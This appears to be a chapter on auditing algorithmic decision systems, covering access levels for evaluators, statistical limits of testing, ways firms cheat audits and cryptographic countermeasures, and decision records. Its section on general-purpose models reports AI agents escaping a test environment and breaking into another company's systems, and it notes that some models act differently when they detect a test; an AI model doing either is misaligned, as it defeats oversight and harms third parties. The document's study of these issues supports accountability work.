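Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how far into the model the probe had access.

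In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained small classifiers to have a wide range of parity gaps and used the probes to estimate them. With the larger probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the classifiers' internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The classifiers had five inputs each, so the figures may not apply to a network with 400. But the explanation should still apply: a parity gap is a difference between averages of outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone. An auditor measuring the lender's gap should therefore ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

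Internal access was more valuable in another experiment, but mainly for detecting kinds of lie that auditors already had examples of. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies told by four language models. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Probes without access to internal layers scored 90 per cent on average after training on 3,000 replies. Probes with access to one internal layer scored 92 per cent after only 100 replies, and 98 per cent after 3,000. On kinds of lie that were absent from their training, even probes with full access and the most data averaged only 67 per cent, and for one kind, deeper access made the results worse.

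### Access to general-purpose models

General-purpose models are harder to test than the lender's network because they have no natural population of questions to sample from and may answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 2 per cent of the time, an auditor must ask it about 150 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once. Grey-box access, which gives limited information about a model's internal workings, can reduce the number of queries needed. For example, if the auditor can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, a single query is enough to reveal the 2 per cent chance of a dangerous one-word answer.

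Charnock and colleagues also recommend that auditors test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. With the ordinary version, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the model lacks dangerous information or has only been trained to withhold it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

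- black-box access and minimal information, for example for a minor update;
- grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with much greater abilities than the last;
- white-box access and comprehensive information, for example when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with so little time can often find only obvious weaknesses, and usually cannot design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. But a longer period has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before releasing it.

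*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, in practice, outsiders' access depends on the developer's discretion and often stops at black-box queries. Investigators had an unusual mixture of access in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

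Although the researchers were working inside the company, they could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even the access to it that Cen and Alur consider the minimum. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data for similar incidents, and permission to run all the models involved and try to reproduce their behaviour.

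In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for this. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would expose trade secrets. This control matters because a forum cannot judge a company on findings it never sees.

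### What a finite test cannot establish

Even if the lender is honest and answers every query with the network it really uses, testing leaves some questions open.

An auditor who tests the network from outside can miss rare failures. Suppose the auditor submits 300 independent random applications and never sees the network approve a loan that the applicant plainly cannot afford. If the network makes this mistake in a share p of cases, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300, which is 5 per cent when p is just under 1 per cent. The auditor therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of just under 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For a lender with 10,000 applications a year, that rate would mean almost 100 such loans a year. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n cases without a failure, the rate could still be about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in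 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean cases, which is three years' worth of applications.

The rule of three gives an upper limit for the average failure rate, but failures may be concentrated in a small group. Of the 60 applicants a year who have been bankrupt, a random sample of 300 will contain about two on average, and one such sample in six will contain none. The network could therefore misjudge every bankrupt applicant and still pass. An auditor can test all 60, but only if someone thinks to check that group. Targeted searches, such as those that use gradients, are better than random sampling at finding rare failures. If a targeted search finds none, however, the auditor cannot apply the rule of three, because the cases were not chosen at random.

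An auditor also cannot be certain about any input that the audit left out, even one that differs only slightly from a tested case. The practical obstacle for the lender's auditor is the number of possible applications, which would exceed 10^120 even if each of the 400 inputs had just two possible values. Kroll and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. The theorem does not rule out proving something about one particular network.

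Kroll and colleagues suggest combining testing with reading the code. If the code shows that a program treats everyone in an income band alike, a single test covers the whole band. This works well for a scorecard, but a neural network has no such bands.

Black-box tests also leave causes uncertain. If the lender uses a separate program to fill in missing incomes, an auditor who submits whole applications tests that program and the network together. Real applicants encounter them this way too, but the auditor cannot tell which of the two produces the parity gap. With outside-the-box access, the auditor could learn that the program exists and ask to test each part separately.

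Finally, an audit describes only the version that the auditor tested. Once the lender retrains its network, the measured gap may no longer be correct. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) treats such changes as a problem in their own right. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data in repeated audits undermines the statistical guarantees. Even honest engineers who adjust the network until it passes on the same 400 applications may improve its treatment of only those applicants. The auditor should draw a new sample for each version, and should repeat the audit periodically even if the network stays the same, because the mix of applicants will change.

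## Can a firm cheat an audit, and can cheating be prevented?

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked how Japanese regulators searched its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and had removed the advertisements they would have found. According to the story, reprinted in Carrier Management (2025), officials used searches of the library as a simple test of how well Meta kept out scams, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. They wanted such advertisements to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, the staff went four days without finding any in their searches. Japan did not require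 Meta to verify all advertisers.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading because the company deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions protected some users, but they also made the searches useless as a test. If the regulators' search terms turned up 5 per cent of all scam advertisements, Meta could delete those, and the same searches would find none while the other 95 per cent stayed online. According to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a fuller reprint, staff later compiled keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for".

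An audit of the lender has the same weakness, because it works only if the lender treats the auditor's cases like any others. A lender that can recognise those cases can change some of its answers to them.

### How few answers a cheat has to change

The lender will often know which cases belong to the audit because current practice requires auditors to announce themselves in advance, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note. In the audit of first-time borrowers, the network approved 120 of 200 applicants from group A and 100 of 200 from group B, a gap of 10 percentage points against a tolerance of 5. If the lender changes ten of group B's refusals to approvals before it sends its answers, group B's reported approval rate rises to 55 per cent and the lender passes, but the ten applicants still get no loan.

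Godinot and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove a general rule. To pass, a cheating firm must alter at least

(d − ε) × n

answers, where d is the true gap on the audit set, ε is the tolerance, and n is the number of people in the smaller group. The proof is short. One altered answer changes one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so an alteration has the most effect in the smaller group, where it closes 1/n of the gap.

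With 200 people in each group, the lender can hide one point of excess by altering 2 of the 400 answers, and ten points by altering 20. Unequal groups make cheating easier. If the audit set had the same mix as the lender's applicants, 88 of the 400 people would come from group B, and the lender could hide ten points by altering 9 answers.

The auditor can set a trap by including some cases for which it already knows the real decision. For example, it could draw all 400 cases from past applicants and privately ask 20 of them for their decision letters. The lender knows how it decided all 400 cases, but not which letters the auditor has seen. If it alters one of those 20 answers, the letter exposes it. For k check cases and m altered answers among n cases in total, Godinot and colleagues put the chance of catching the cheat at

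1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the firm cannot recognise a check case. With 20 check cases that the lender cannot recognise at all (q = 1), the auditor has about a 10 per cent chance of catching a lender that alters 2 answers and a 64 per cent chance of catching one that alters 20. If the lender can spot a fifth of the check cases, these chances fall to 8 and 56 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of catching 20 alterations, the auditor would need nearly 60 letters.

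Check cases therefore work against large frauds but often miss small ones, and a lender just over the tolerance needs only a small one to pass. A mismatch proves cheating only if the auditor tested the version of the network that made the original decision. If the lender has retrained the network since then, an honest answer may differ from the letter.

### Changing the model after the audit

A lender can also answer every query honestly and then replace the network the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a firm could add in this way, if the new model must still give the same answer on every audited case. Whichever cases the auditor picks, the firm can widen the gap by at least

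(N − B)/s

as long as N is larger than B. The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of people whose decisions the firm could reverse to widen the gap. They are the people it refused in the favoured group and the people it approved in the other group.
- B is the number of cases the auditor tests. (It has nothing to do with group B.)
- s is the number of people in the larger group.

Each test can protect at most one of the N people, so the firm can still reverse at least N − B decisions. Each reversal widens the gap by at least 1/s.

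Suppose 2,000 people apply for a first loan, 1,000 from each group. The lender has improved its network, which now approves 60 per cent of group A and 55 per cent of group B, and it passes the audit honestly. N is the 400 people refused in group A plus the 550 approved in group B, or 950. If the auditor tests 400 cases, the lender can then widen the gap by (950 − 400)/1,000, or 55 points, from 5 points to 60, without contradicting any audited answer. The formula is exact here because the groups are the same size. For unequal groups, the possible increase may be larger.

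This calculation makes some extreme assumptions. The lender can use any model that matches the 400 audited answers, however strange, does not care how much money it loses by refusing good borrowers and approving bad ones, and is never tested again. The auditor spends all 400 tests on people whose decisions the lender would want to reverse. A real auditor also has to measure the gap, which requires testing ordinary cases. If it takes 200 people from each group and must estimate the gap to within 5 points, it can protect at most 220 of the 950, and the lender can add 73 points to the gap.

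Verma and colleagues found much smaller increases in bias when they limited the firm to real types of model. Using data on students' performance, German credit and COMPAS scores, they searched for the most biased model that still matched the audited answers. When the firm used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the COMPAS data, it could add very little bias once the auditor had tested more than about 50 people. Such a model cannot easily treat the audited people differently from similar people.

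That result is only partly reassuring because, as Godinot and colleagues point out, a firm can override individual answers without retraining its model. The lender could check each applicant against a list of the 400 who were audited, return the audited answers for those people, and treat everyone else as it liked. The main restraint would then be the cost of bad lending decisions. A model can also change without any intent to cheat. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

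### Using knowledge the firm does not have

An auditor with independent information about the right answers can check whether the lender's answers are believable. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor with its own labelled data, which here would be a record of which applicants later repaid their loans. The auditor sets a limit on how often an honest model should disagree with those labels and treats any firm whose model exceeds it as cheating.

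Suppose the best credit models misjudge 10 per cent of applicants. The auditor would then accept up to 40 disagreements with the labels in 400 cases. If the unaltered answers of the lender's network differed from the labels in 30 cases, the lender could alter ten answers and stay within the limit, even if every alteration made an answer wrong. Ten alterations would be enough to hide five points.

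The auditor must keep its data secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a firm that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Secrecy reduces the problem but does not always remove it. In experiments with US employment data and photographs of celebrities, firms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, depending on how many disagreements the auditor would accept. When the task was to judge whether a celebrity was smiling, the auditor could eventually prevent cheating by testing more cases, up to 5,000. Good models rarely get this task wrong, so the auditor could set a strict limit on disagreements. In the other tasks, some unfairness stayed hidden however many cases the auditor used. Predicting whether a borrower will repay is harder than recognising a smile, so a lender could probably still hide some unfairness. The auditor would also struggle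 to find out whether people the lender refused would have repaid, unless they had borrowed elsewhere.

### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to stop the firm from learning which answers count. For the lender, it would work like this:

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a long list of applications, say 2,000.
2. The lender runs all of them through its network, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a short digest of the table. If it later changes an answer, the table will no longer match the digest.
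3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and retrieves their answers without revealing which ones it picked.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the answers with any check cases.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one entry of a database without showing its owner which entry. It relies on a form of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In the simplest version, the auditor sends 2,000 encrypted numbers, a 1 for the application it wants and a 0 for each of the others. The lender, which cannot tell them apart, multiplies each number by the corresponding answer and adds the results. The zeros cancel every answer except the one the auditor wants, and only the auditor can decrypt the total. Godinot and colleagues report that a query takes about a millisecond on a table large enough for a million yes-or-no answers.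 The auditor sees only the 400 answers it asked for, so the lender reveals no more than in an ordinary audit.

The longer list does not by itself make cheating easier to detect. To cut the gap on the whole list from 10 points to 5, the lender must alter 50 of the 2,000 answers, the same 2.5 per cent as 10 out of 400, so a check case is no more likely to expose it than before. But the lender can no longer be sure of passing. If the gap on the full list is exactly 5 points, a random 400 cases will show a gap of more than 5 about half the time. A lender that wants better odds must alter more answers, which raises the risk of detection.

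Godinot and colleagues tested the method on simulated firms that wanted to hide half of their unfairness. On the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute and 50 check cases, the chance of detection rose from 68 to 90 per cent. On a dataset of hateful posts in which the smaller group made up 8 per cent, it rose from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. The method therefore needs enough people from each group. It also needs enough audited cases to measure the gap well. With only 200 people from each group, even a lender that removed the gap from the list entirely would show a gap of more than 5 points about a quarter of the time.

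The lender still sees the full list and could treat everyone on it more generously than its real applicants. Only the check cases connect the list to the lender's ordinary decisions. Godinot and colleagues describe a stronger method, in which the firm runs its model on encrypted applications that it cannot read, but this requires far more computation.

### Tests without warning

Another remedy is to keep testing through the channels that ordinary applicants use, so that the lender does not know when it is being audited. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call for continuous or adaptive audits because a firm can change its model after a single one. Repetition also makes up for weak tests. If one audit has a 10 per cent chance of catching a small cheat, 12 audits have about a 70 per cent chance of catching it at least once, provided that the lender cheats every time and the auditor uses new check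 cases for each audit.

The new cases are essential. Meta could clean up its search results because people kept searching for the same terms. An auditor testing the lender would have to find realistic applicants, since a lender that looks up everyone's credit history will quickly notice invented people. Volunteers who were already applying for loans would be more convincing, though they may differ from other applicants.

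Unannounced tests also reduce the risk from software that changes its behaviour during a test. Kroll and colleagues recall that Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. Some AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, although nobody designed them to, so even an honest firm could give the auditor misleading results.

### Committing to a rule in advance

The remedies so far try to catch a lender that has cheated. Kroll and colleagues proposed in 2017 that firms and agencies should instead build their systems so that anyone can verify each decision. Their aim is procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker settles on one rule in advance and applies it to every case. They want four guarantees:

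- the decision-maker used the same rule for every decision;
- it fixed and recorded the rule before it knew who the decision subjects would be;
- anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision;
- no interested party controlled any random choices.

The scheme relies on two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The lender's software combines a file with a secret key to produce a short string of characters, which the lender publishes. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the lender cannot later produce a different file that matches it. To open the envelope, the lender reveals the file and the key, and anyone can check that they produce the same string. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Together, the tools would work as follows for a loan:

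1. *Commit to the rule.* Before the year's applications arrive, the lender publishes a commitment to its network, including every weight, in a place that establishes the date, such as a newspaper.
2. *Decide.* When someone applies, the lender runs the network on her application. It publishes one commitment to her 400 inputs and another to the decision.
3. *Prove.* The lender publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed network, given the committed inputs, produces the committed decision.
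4. *Check.* Anyone can verify the proof, and can compare the commitments to see that the lender used the same network for everyone. The applicant's finances, the decision and the weights all stay secret.
5. *Open, if necessary.* If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to reveal the network and her inputs, and can check that they match the commitments.

The proof is essential because, with a commitment alone, the lender could publish a meaningless string and later be unable to open it. A court would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it had done.

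To make the proof, the lender's software turns the network's arithmetic into a long list of equations that hold only if every step is correct. The checker issues random challenges instead of repeating the calculation, and a lender that had altered a step would almost certainly fail them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual method for checking sums, which make up most of a network's work. Each short round of questions halves the size of the problem, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

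Kroll and colleagues illustrate their scheme with the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 immigrants a year permanent residence. Some applicants suspect that the government favours particular people, and programming errors led to incorrect initial results in the lottery for the 2012 fiscal year. Publishing the program would not settle these doubts, because it took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could repeat a draw. Applicants also do not want their names made public. Under the scheme, the State Department would commit to its program and to the applications. It would then take a random starting number from a source it does not control, such as a public ceremony, and prove that the program and the starting number produced the announced winners. The Department could still add invented applicants and give their places to people it favoured, and Kroll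 and colleagues admit that ruling this out is technically hard.

The scheme would prevent both kinds of cheating by the lender if the lender commits to its network before the auditor chooses the cases. If every answer in the audit comes with a proof, the lender cannot alter any of them. If every later decision comes with a proof that refers to the same commitment, the lender cannot switch networks after the audit without everyone noticing. It also cannot build exceptions for the audited applicants into the network, because it does not know who they will be when it commits. It could still build in exceptions for everyone who applied last year if it expects the auditor to choose from them, so the auditor should include people who applied after the commitment.

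### What the proofs cost

The main practical obstacle is how long it takes to make a proof. Checking one usually takes at most a few seconds. The table shows proving times collected in *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and by Xia and colleagues. A forward pass is one run of an input through a network, and a token is a word or part of a word. The systems used different hardware and security levels, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

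| What the system proves | Time to make the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One token from a model with 7 billion weights, using a general-purpose tool | about 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| A forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights | 803 seconds, plus 986 seconds to commit to the model | *DiFR* |
| A forward pass of a model with 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
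| A forward pass of GPT-2, a small language model | 22 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| One token from Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, using a system from the company Attestable | 0.02 seconds | Xia and colleagues |

Proofs take much longer to produce than the calculations they certify. Xia and colleagues explain that a proof has to account for every intermediate value in the network and uses special arithmetic, often on very large numbers, that AI chips are not designed for. One training step that adjusts a large model takes about a thousand times longer to prove than to run.

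The lender could still manage this amount of computing. GPT-2 has 124 million weights, probably far more than a network that reads 400 numbers would need. Even at 22 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 decisions a year would take about two and a half days of computing. If the lender used a language model with 13 billion weights and needed one forward pass per application, the proofs would take one processor about three months. Written assessments would take longer, because the model generates many tokens for each one.

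The network covered by the proof may also differ slightly from the one the lender uses. Before producing a proof, the systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert a model's weights to whole numbers or fixed decimals. This rounding could change the result for a borderline applicant, so the lender would have to make its real decisions with the rounded network.

Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. The faster method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* lets a client check a result in about 12 milliseconds, but it depends on an assumption about how neural networks behave that cryptography does not guarantee. Secure chips are also fast, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer. A regulator with legal powers could avoid proofs. The lender would publish the commitments and give the regulator a sealed copy of the network, and the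 regulator would rerun 300 decisions chosen at random. If 1 per cent of the lender's results differed from the committed network's, the regulator would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The public would have to trust the regulator, whereas anyone can check a proof.

### The same rule, but not necessarily a good one

Kroll and colleagues stress that procedural regularity does not guarantee that a rule is good policy. Commitments and proofs protect an applicant from a clerk who singles her out, but not from a rule that treats her whole group badly. The lender's network refuses half of the people in group B who would have repaid, and the lender could still give valid proofs that it had applied this network faithfully to all 10,000 applicants.

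The proofs also don't show whether the inputs are true. If the lender records an applicant's income as £12,000 instead of £21,000, the proof will confirm that the network correctly refused someone earning £12,000. The applicant can find the mistake only if the lender lets her open the commitment to her own inputs. And if a loan officer overrules the network, the proof covers only the network's part of the decision.

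A lender can use the same tools to prove more than consistency. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request other calculations on the data or the weights, such as a count of the loans to group B, and receive a proof with each answer. The provider does not have to reveal the data or the model.

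Someone still has to decide which properties the lender should prove, and on which cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes certificates showing that a model meets a standard of accuracy or fairness on a given test dataset. A lender that chose the dataset itself could pick easy cases and still obtain a valid certificate. Cryptography prevents the lender from lying about the result, but the auditor has to make sure that the test was meaningful.

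### Auditors who help the firm

All these methods depend on an auditor who wants to find the truth. An auditor paid by the lender may hope to be hired again, and one who secretly works for the lender may invent results.

Collusion is a particular danger when several auditors combine their findings. A single hospital, employer or charity may have too few cases to test a model properly, so *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which each participant submits its own queries and shares only the totals. The others cannot check these totals because the queries are confidential. Suppose honest auditors together find that a lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 of 1,000 from group B. A dishonest auditor then reports 112 invented approvals in group B. This raises group B's approval rate to 55 per cent (612 of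 1,112), close enough to group A's 60 per cent for the lender to pass.

Biswas and colleagues simulated this with a language model that judged whether online comments were toxic. The rates at which it flagged comments about Christians and Muslims differed by 23 points, but when 2 of the 22 auditors were dishonest, the model appeared fair. Discarding unusual reports does not solve the problem, because an honest auditor may have unusual cases. A hospital in a mainly Muslim district, for instance, will submit different totals from the rest.

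The proposed defence compares each auditor's reports with its own past reports. The audit runs in rounds, each with a fixed number of queries. An honest auditor draws from the same cases each time, so its results stay fairly steady, whereas a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its numbers to cancel out what the others find. The method gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent. Even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed. Models close to the permitted limit of unfairness were the hardest to judge, because a small false shift in the results can reverse the verdict. The defence also assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate, but a firm that had recruited several of them could easily have them do so.

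An audit can mislead people even if none of its numbers are invented. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance that a firm complies with laws or norms. False assurance is especially likely when a firm audits itself or nobody has set clear standards. After privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme, but these assessments measure the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company in several cases during the same period, some of which suggested it had broken wiretapping law.

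An auditor paid by the firm can still write a critical report. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at the law firm Relman Colfax. Their 89-page final report in 2020 called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Facebook had not committed to act on the findings, and nobody outside the company could compel it to. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that it would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them.

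The lender's auditor would therefore need protection to stay independent. A regulator could appoint the auditor and charge the lender, so that the auditor would not lose its next contract over a harsh report. The regulator could also set the tolerance and the method before the audit begins, and require the auditor to publish the results, whatever they are. If the lender failed the audit, the regulator would need the power to order changes and have the new network tested.

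## What must be recorded about each decision?

An audit describes how a system treats many people, but a court hearing one applicant's complaint needs to know what happened to her, and it can find out only if the lender kept a record of that decision. The lender can keep such records even if it cannot explain its network.

### Reviewability

A decision process is reviewable if it leaves enough records for an outsider to assess it. Cobbe and colleagues took this idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing a decision generally asks whether the official reached it properly, not whether the outcome was right. The official must consider all relevant information, ignore irrelevant information and rely on accurate facts. She may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons,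 so its courts are used to judging a process without a full account of anyone's thinking.

A reviewer could ask the lender similar questions without understanding its network. For example, if a loan officer confirmed all 300 refusals that the network proposed last month and spent ten seconds on each, she probably left the decisions to the network. Cobbe and colleagues take from public law the practice of examining the whole process, which they divide into four stages, but they do not want to impose public-law standards on private firms.

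| Stage | What happens | Records the lender should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Managers define the problem, assess the likely effects, and buy data or software | The aim and the reasons for it; minutes of the meetings that discussed it; the impact assessment and who carried it out; contracts with suppliers |
| Model building | Developers collect and prepare data, then train and test the model | Where the data came from; how developers handled missing values; the models they tried and rejected; test results, including the definition of fairness; managers' approvals |
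| Decision-making | The lender puts the system into service, staff use it, and the lender acts on the results | Staff training and procedures; the inputs and output for each application; what the officer saw and did; what happened afterwards |
| Investigation | The lender or an outsider audits the process, and the lender discloses information | Who carried out the audit, why and how; the findings and any repairs; what the lender disclosed, to whom and when |

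Design documents cover much of the first two stages, and the framework adds a way to trace a single decision back through every stage. Suppose an applicant complains that the lender overestimated her rent. The decision record shows that a program filled in the figure because she had left it blank. The model-building records show that a developer chose to use postcode averages, and the commissioning records show that the lender bought those averages from a supplier. The lender's contract should require the supplier to answer questions, which is why Cobbe and colleagues include procurement.

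They also insist that the lender record what staff actually do, because practice often differs from the manual. But they advise against recording everything, because too much information can hide what matters and endanger people's privacy. Records should be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

### A record of one refused loan

Here is what the lender might store about one applicant.

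| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Number 4,417, for a loan of £5,000; received at a branch on 14 May 2026 at 10:02 |
| Inputs as received | 400 entries, each with its source. Income: £12,000, typed by a clerk from a paper form (scan attached). Missed payments: 3, from a credit bureau. Rent: blank |
| Inputs changed before scoring | Rent: a program filled in £640 a month, the average for her postcode |
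| Model version | Network 2.1, approved on 12 January 2026, with a digest of its weights |
| Score | 0.81, the predicted chance that no payment will be more than 30 days late in the first year |
| Threshold | 0.85, from version 12 of the credit policy |
| Human action | Officer 27 opened the file at 10:40:05, did not open an attached letter from a hospital, and confirmed the refusal at 10:40:49 |
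| Notice | Copy of the letter that the lender emailed on 15 May 2026 at 09:00 |

*Was the data wrong?* A reviewer can compare each entry with its source. Here the scanned form gives an income of £21,000, so the clerk swapped two digits. If the lender had stored only the number the clerk entered, the reviewer would have seen a low income and no sign of a mistake.

*Did the lender use the right model?* The reviewer calculates the digest of the approved network's weights and checks that it matches the one in the record, since any change to the weights would alter it. (With the cryptographic proofs described earlier, outsiders could check this without seeing the weights.)

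*Did a person override the network?* Officer 27 did not override it, and she spent 44 seconds on the file without opening the letter, which might have explained the missed payments. The reviewer can ask her why she didn't open it, since there is no way to tell what she was thinking.

Checking whether the lender treated like cases alike takes many records. Suppose 180 applicants last year scored just below the threshold, 120 from group A and 60 from group B, and officers overruled the network to approve 24 from group A and 3 from group B. The rates are 20 and 5 per cent. If officers treated the groups alike, chance would produce a difference this large about 1 per cent of the time. The officers may have had good grounds, but a regulator could use the records to find the 180 files and check.

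The record must allow a reviewer to reproduce the result. The reviewer loads the archived network, enters the stored inputs and checks that the score is again 0.81. Starting from the inputs as received also tests the program that filled in the rent, so the lender must archive that program and the postcode averages it used that day. If the score differs, either the record is wrong or other software took part in the decision.

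The reviewer can then correct the income and run the network again. If the score rises to 0.88, the clerk's mistake caused the loan denial. The reviewer can establish this without knowing why the network gives income so much weight. The storage required does not justify failing to keep the inputs, since 400 numbers for each of 10,000 applicants take up about 32 megabytes a year.

### The Houston teachers

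The Houston teachers' lawsuit depended on whether people could check a score in this way. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with a statistical system from a private company, SAS. The system compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. SAS divided the result by its standard error, and a teacher whose final figure was below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. The district wanted to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

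The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS treated its software as a trade secret and did not show it even to the district, which never verified the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores. The teachers' expert could not replicate them either, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would get.

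The judge compared the case with one in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over a drug test, and the laboratory's samples no longer existed when they wanted an independent test. An appeals court had ruled that they were entitled to run their own tests, and the judge thought the same principle applied to the teachers' scores. A teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error. The judge therefore refused to dismiss the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure. He wrote that if secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

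The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, that the ratings were irrational, too vague, and a breach of equal protection, and said the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The ruling was not a final judgment, and the two sides settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the union's press release, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge.

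The obstacle in Houston was secrecy. SAS had the equations, code and data, and could recalculate the scores. The judge used "accurate" to mean that properly working software had calculated a score from the right data by SAS's own method, not that the score measured good teaching. An expert could check accuracy in this sense by rerunning the software, even if nobody could explain the method. A network that nobody can explain might therefore pass the same test if its owner let experts rerun its decisions, although the court did not consider such a network.

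The case also shows that one person's record may not be enough to check a decision. The district told teachers that correcting one score would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. A teacher therefore needed data on all the other teachers to check her own score. The lender's trained network scores each application separately. But if the lender approved the 7,000 highest-scoring applicants each year instead of using a fixed threshold, someone reviewing a refusal would need all 10,000 applicants' records.

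### When is a record sufficient?

A record can have every field filled in and still be of little use. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and if someone with only the record and the items it cites can explain the outcome, see the limits of what it means, work through the decision again, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. The loan record covers about half of them: what the applicant asked for, what material the lender considered, who decided, under which rule, and with what result.

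The record leaves out why the case needed judgement, what the refusal does not establish, which facts the refusal depends on, which steps nobody can repeat, and where to send a challenge. Another lender that sees the word "refused" may conclude that the applicant would not repay, when her score was just 0.04 below a threshold on one day. The lender that refused her should also record that a reviewer can reproduce the network's score but not the officer's judgement.

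Software can check only some of this. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 faulty versions. A standard format check caught all 51 versions with a missing section but none of the other 113, which had faults such as empty fields or contradictory entries. Brandes designed further checks to catch those 113, and they did. But every check accepted a false record that reported a split vote as unanimous. Detecting that would take evidence from outside the record, such as the voting software's own log.

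An accurate record of a bad decision is still valuable. In another invented example, a system took a rule about changes made after a medical trial began and applied it to a change made before the trial. The record gave the correct dates for the change and the start of the trial, so a reader who applied the rule again would find the mistake.

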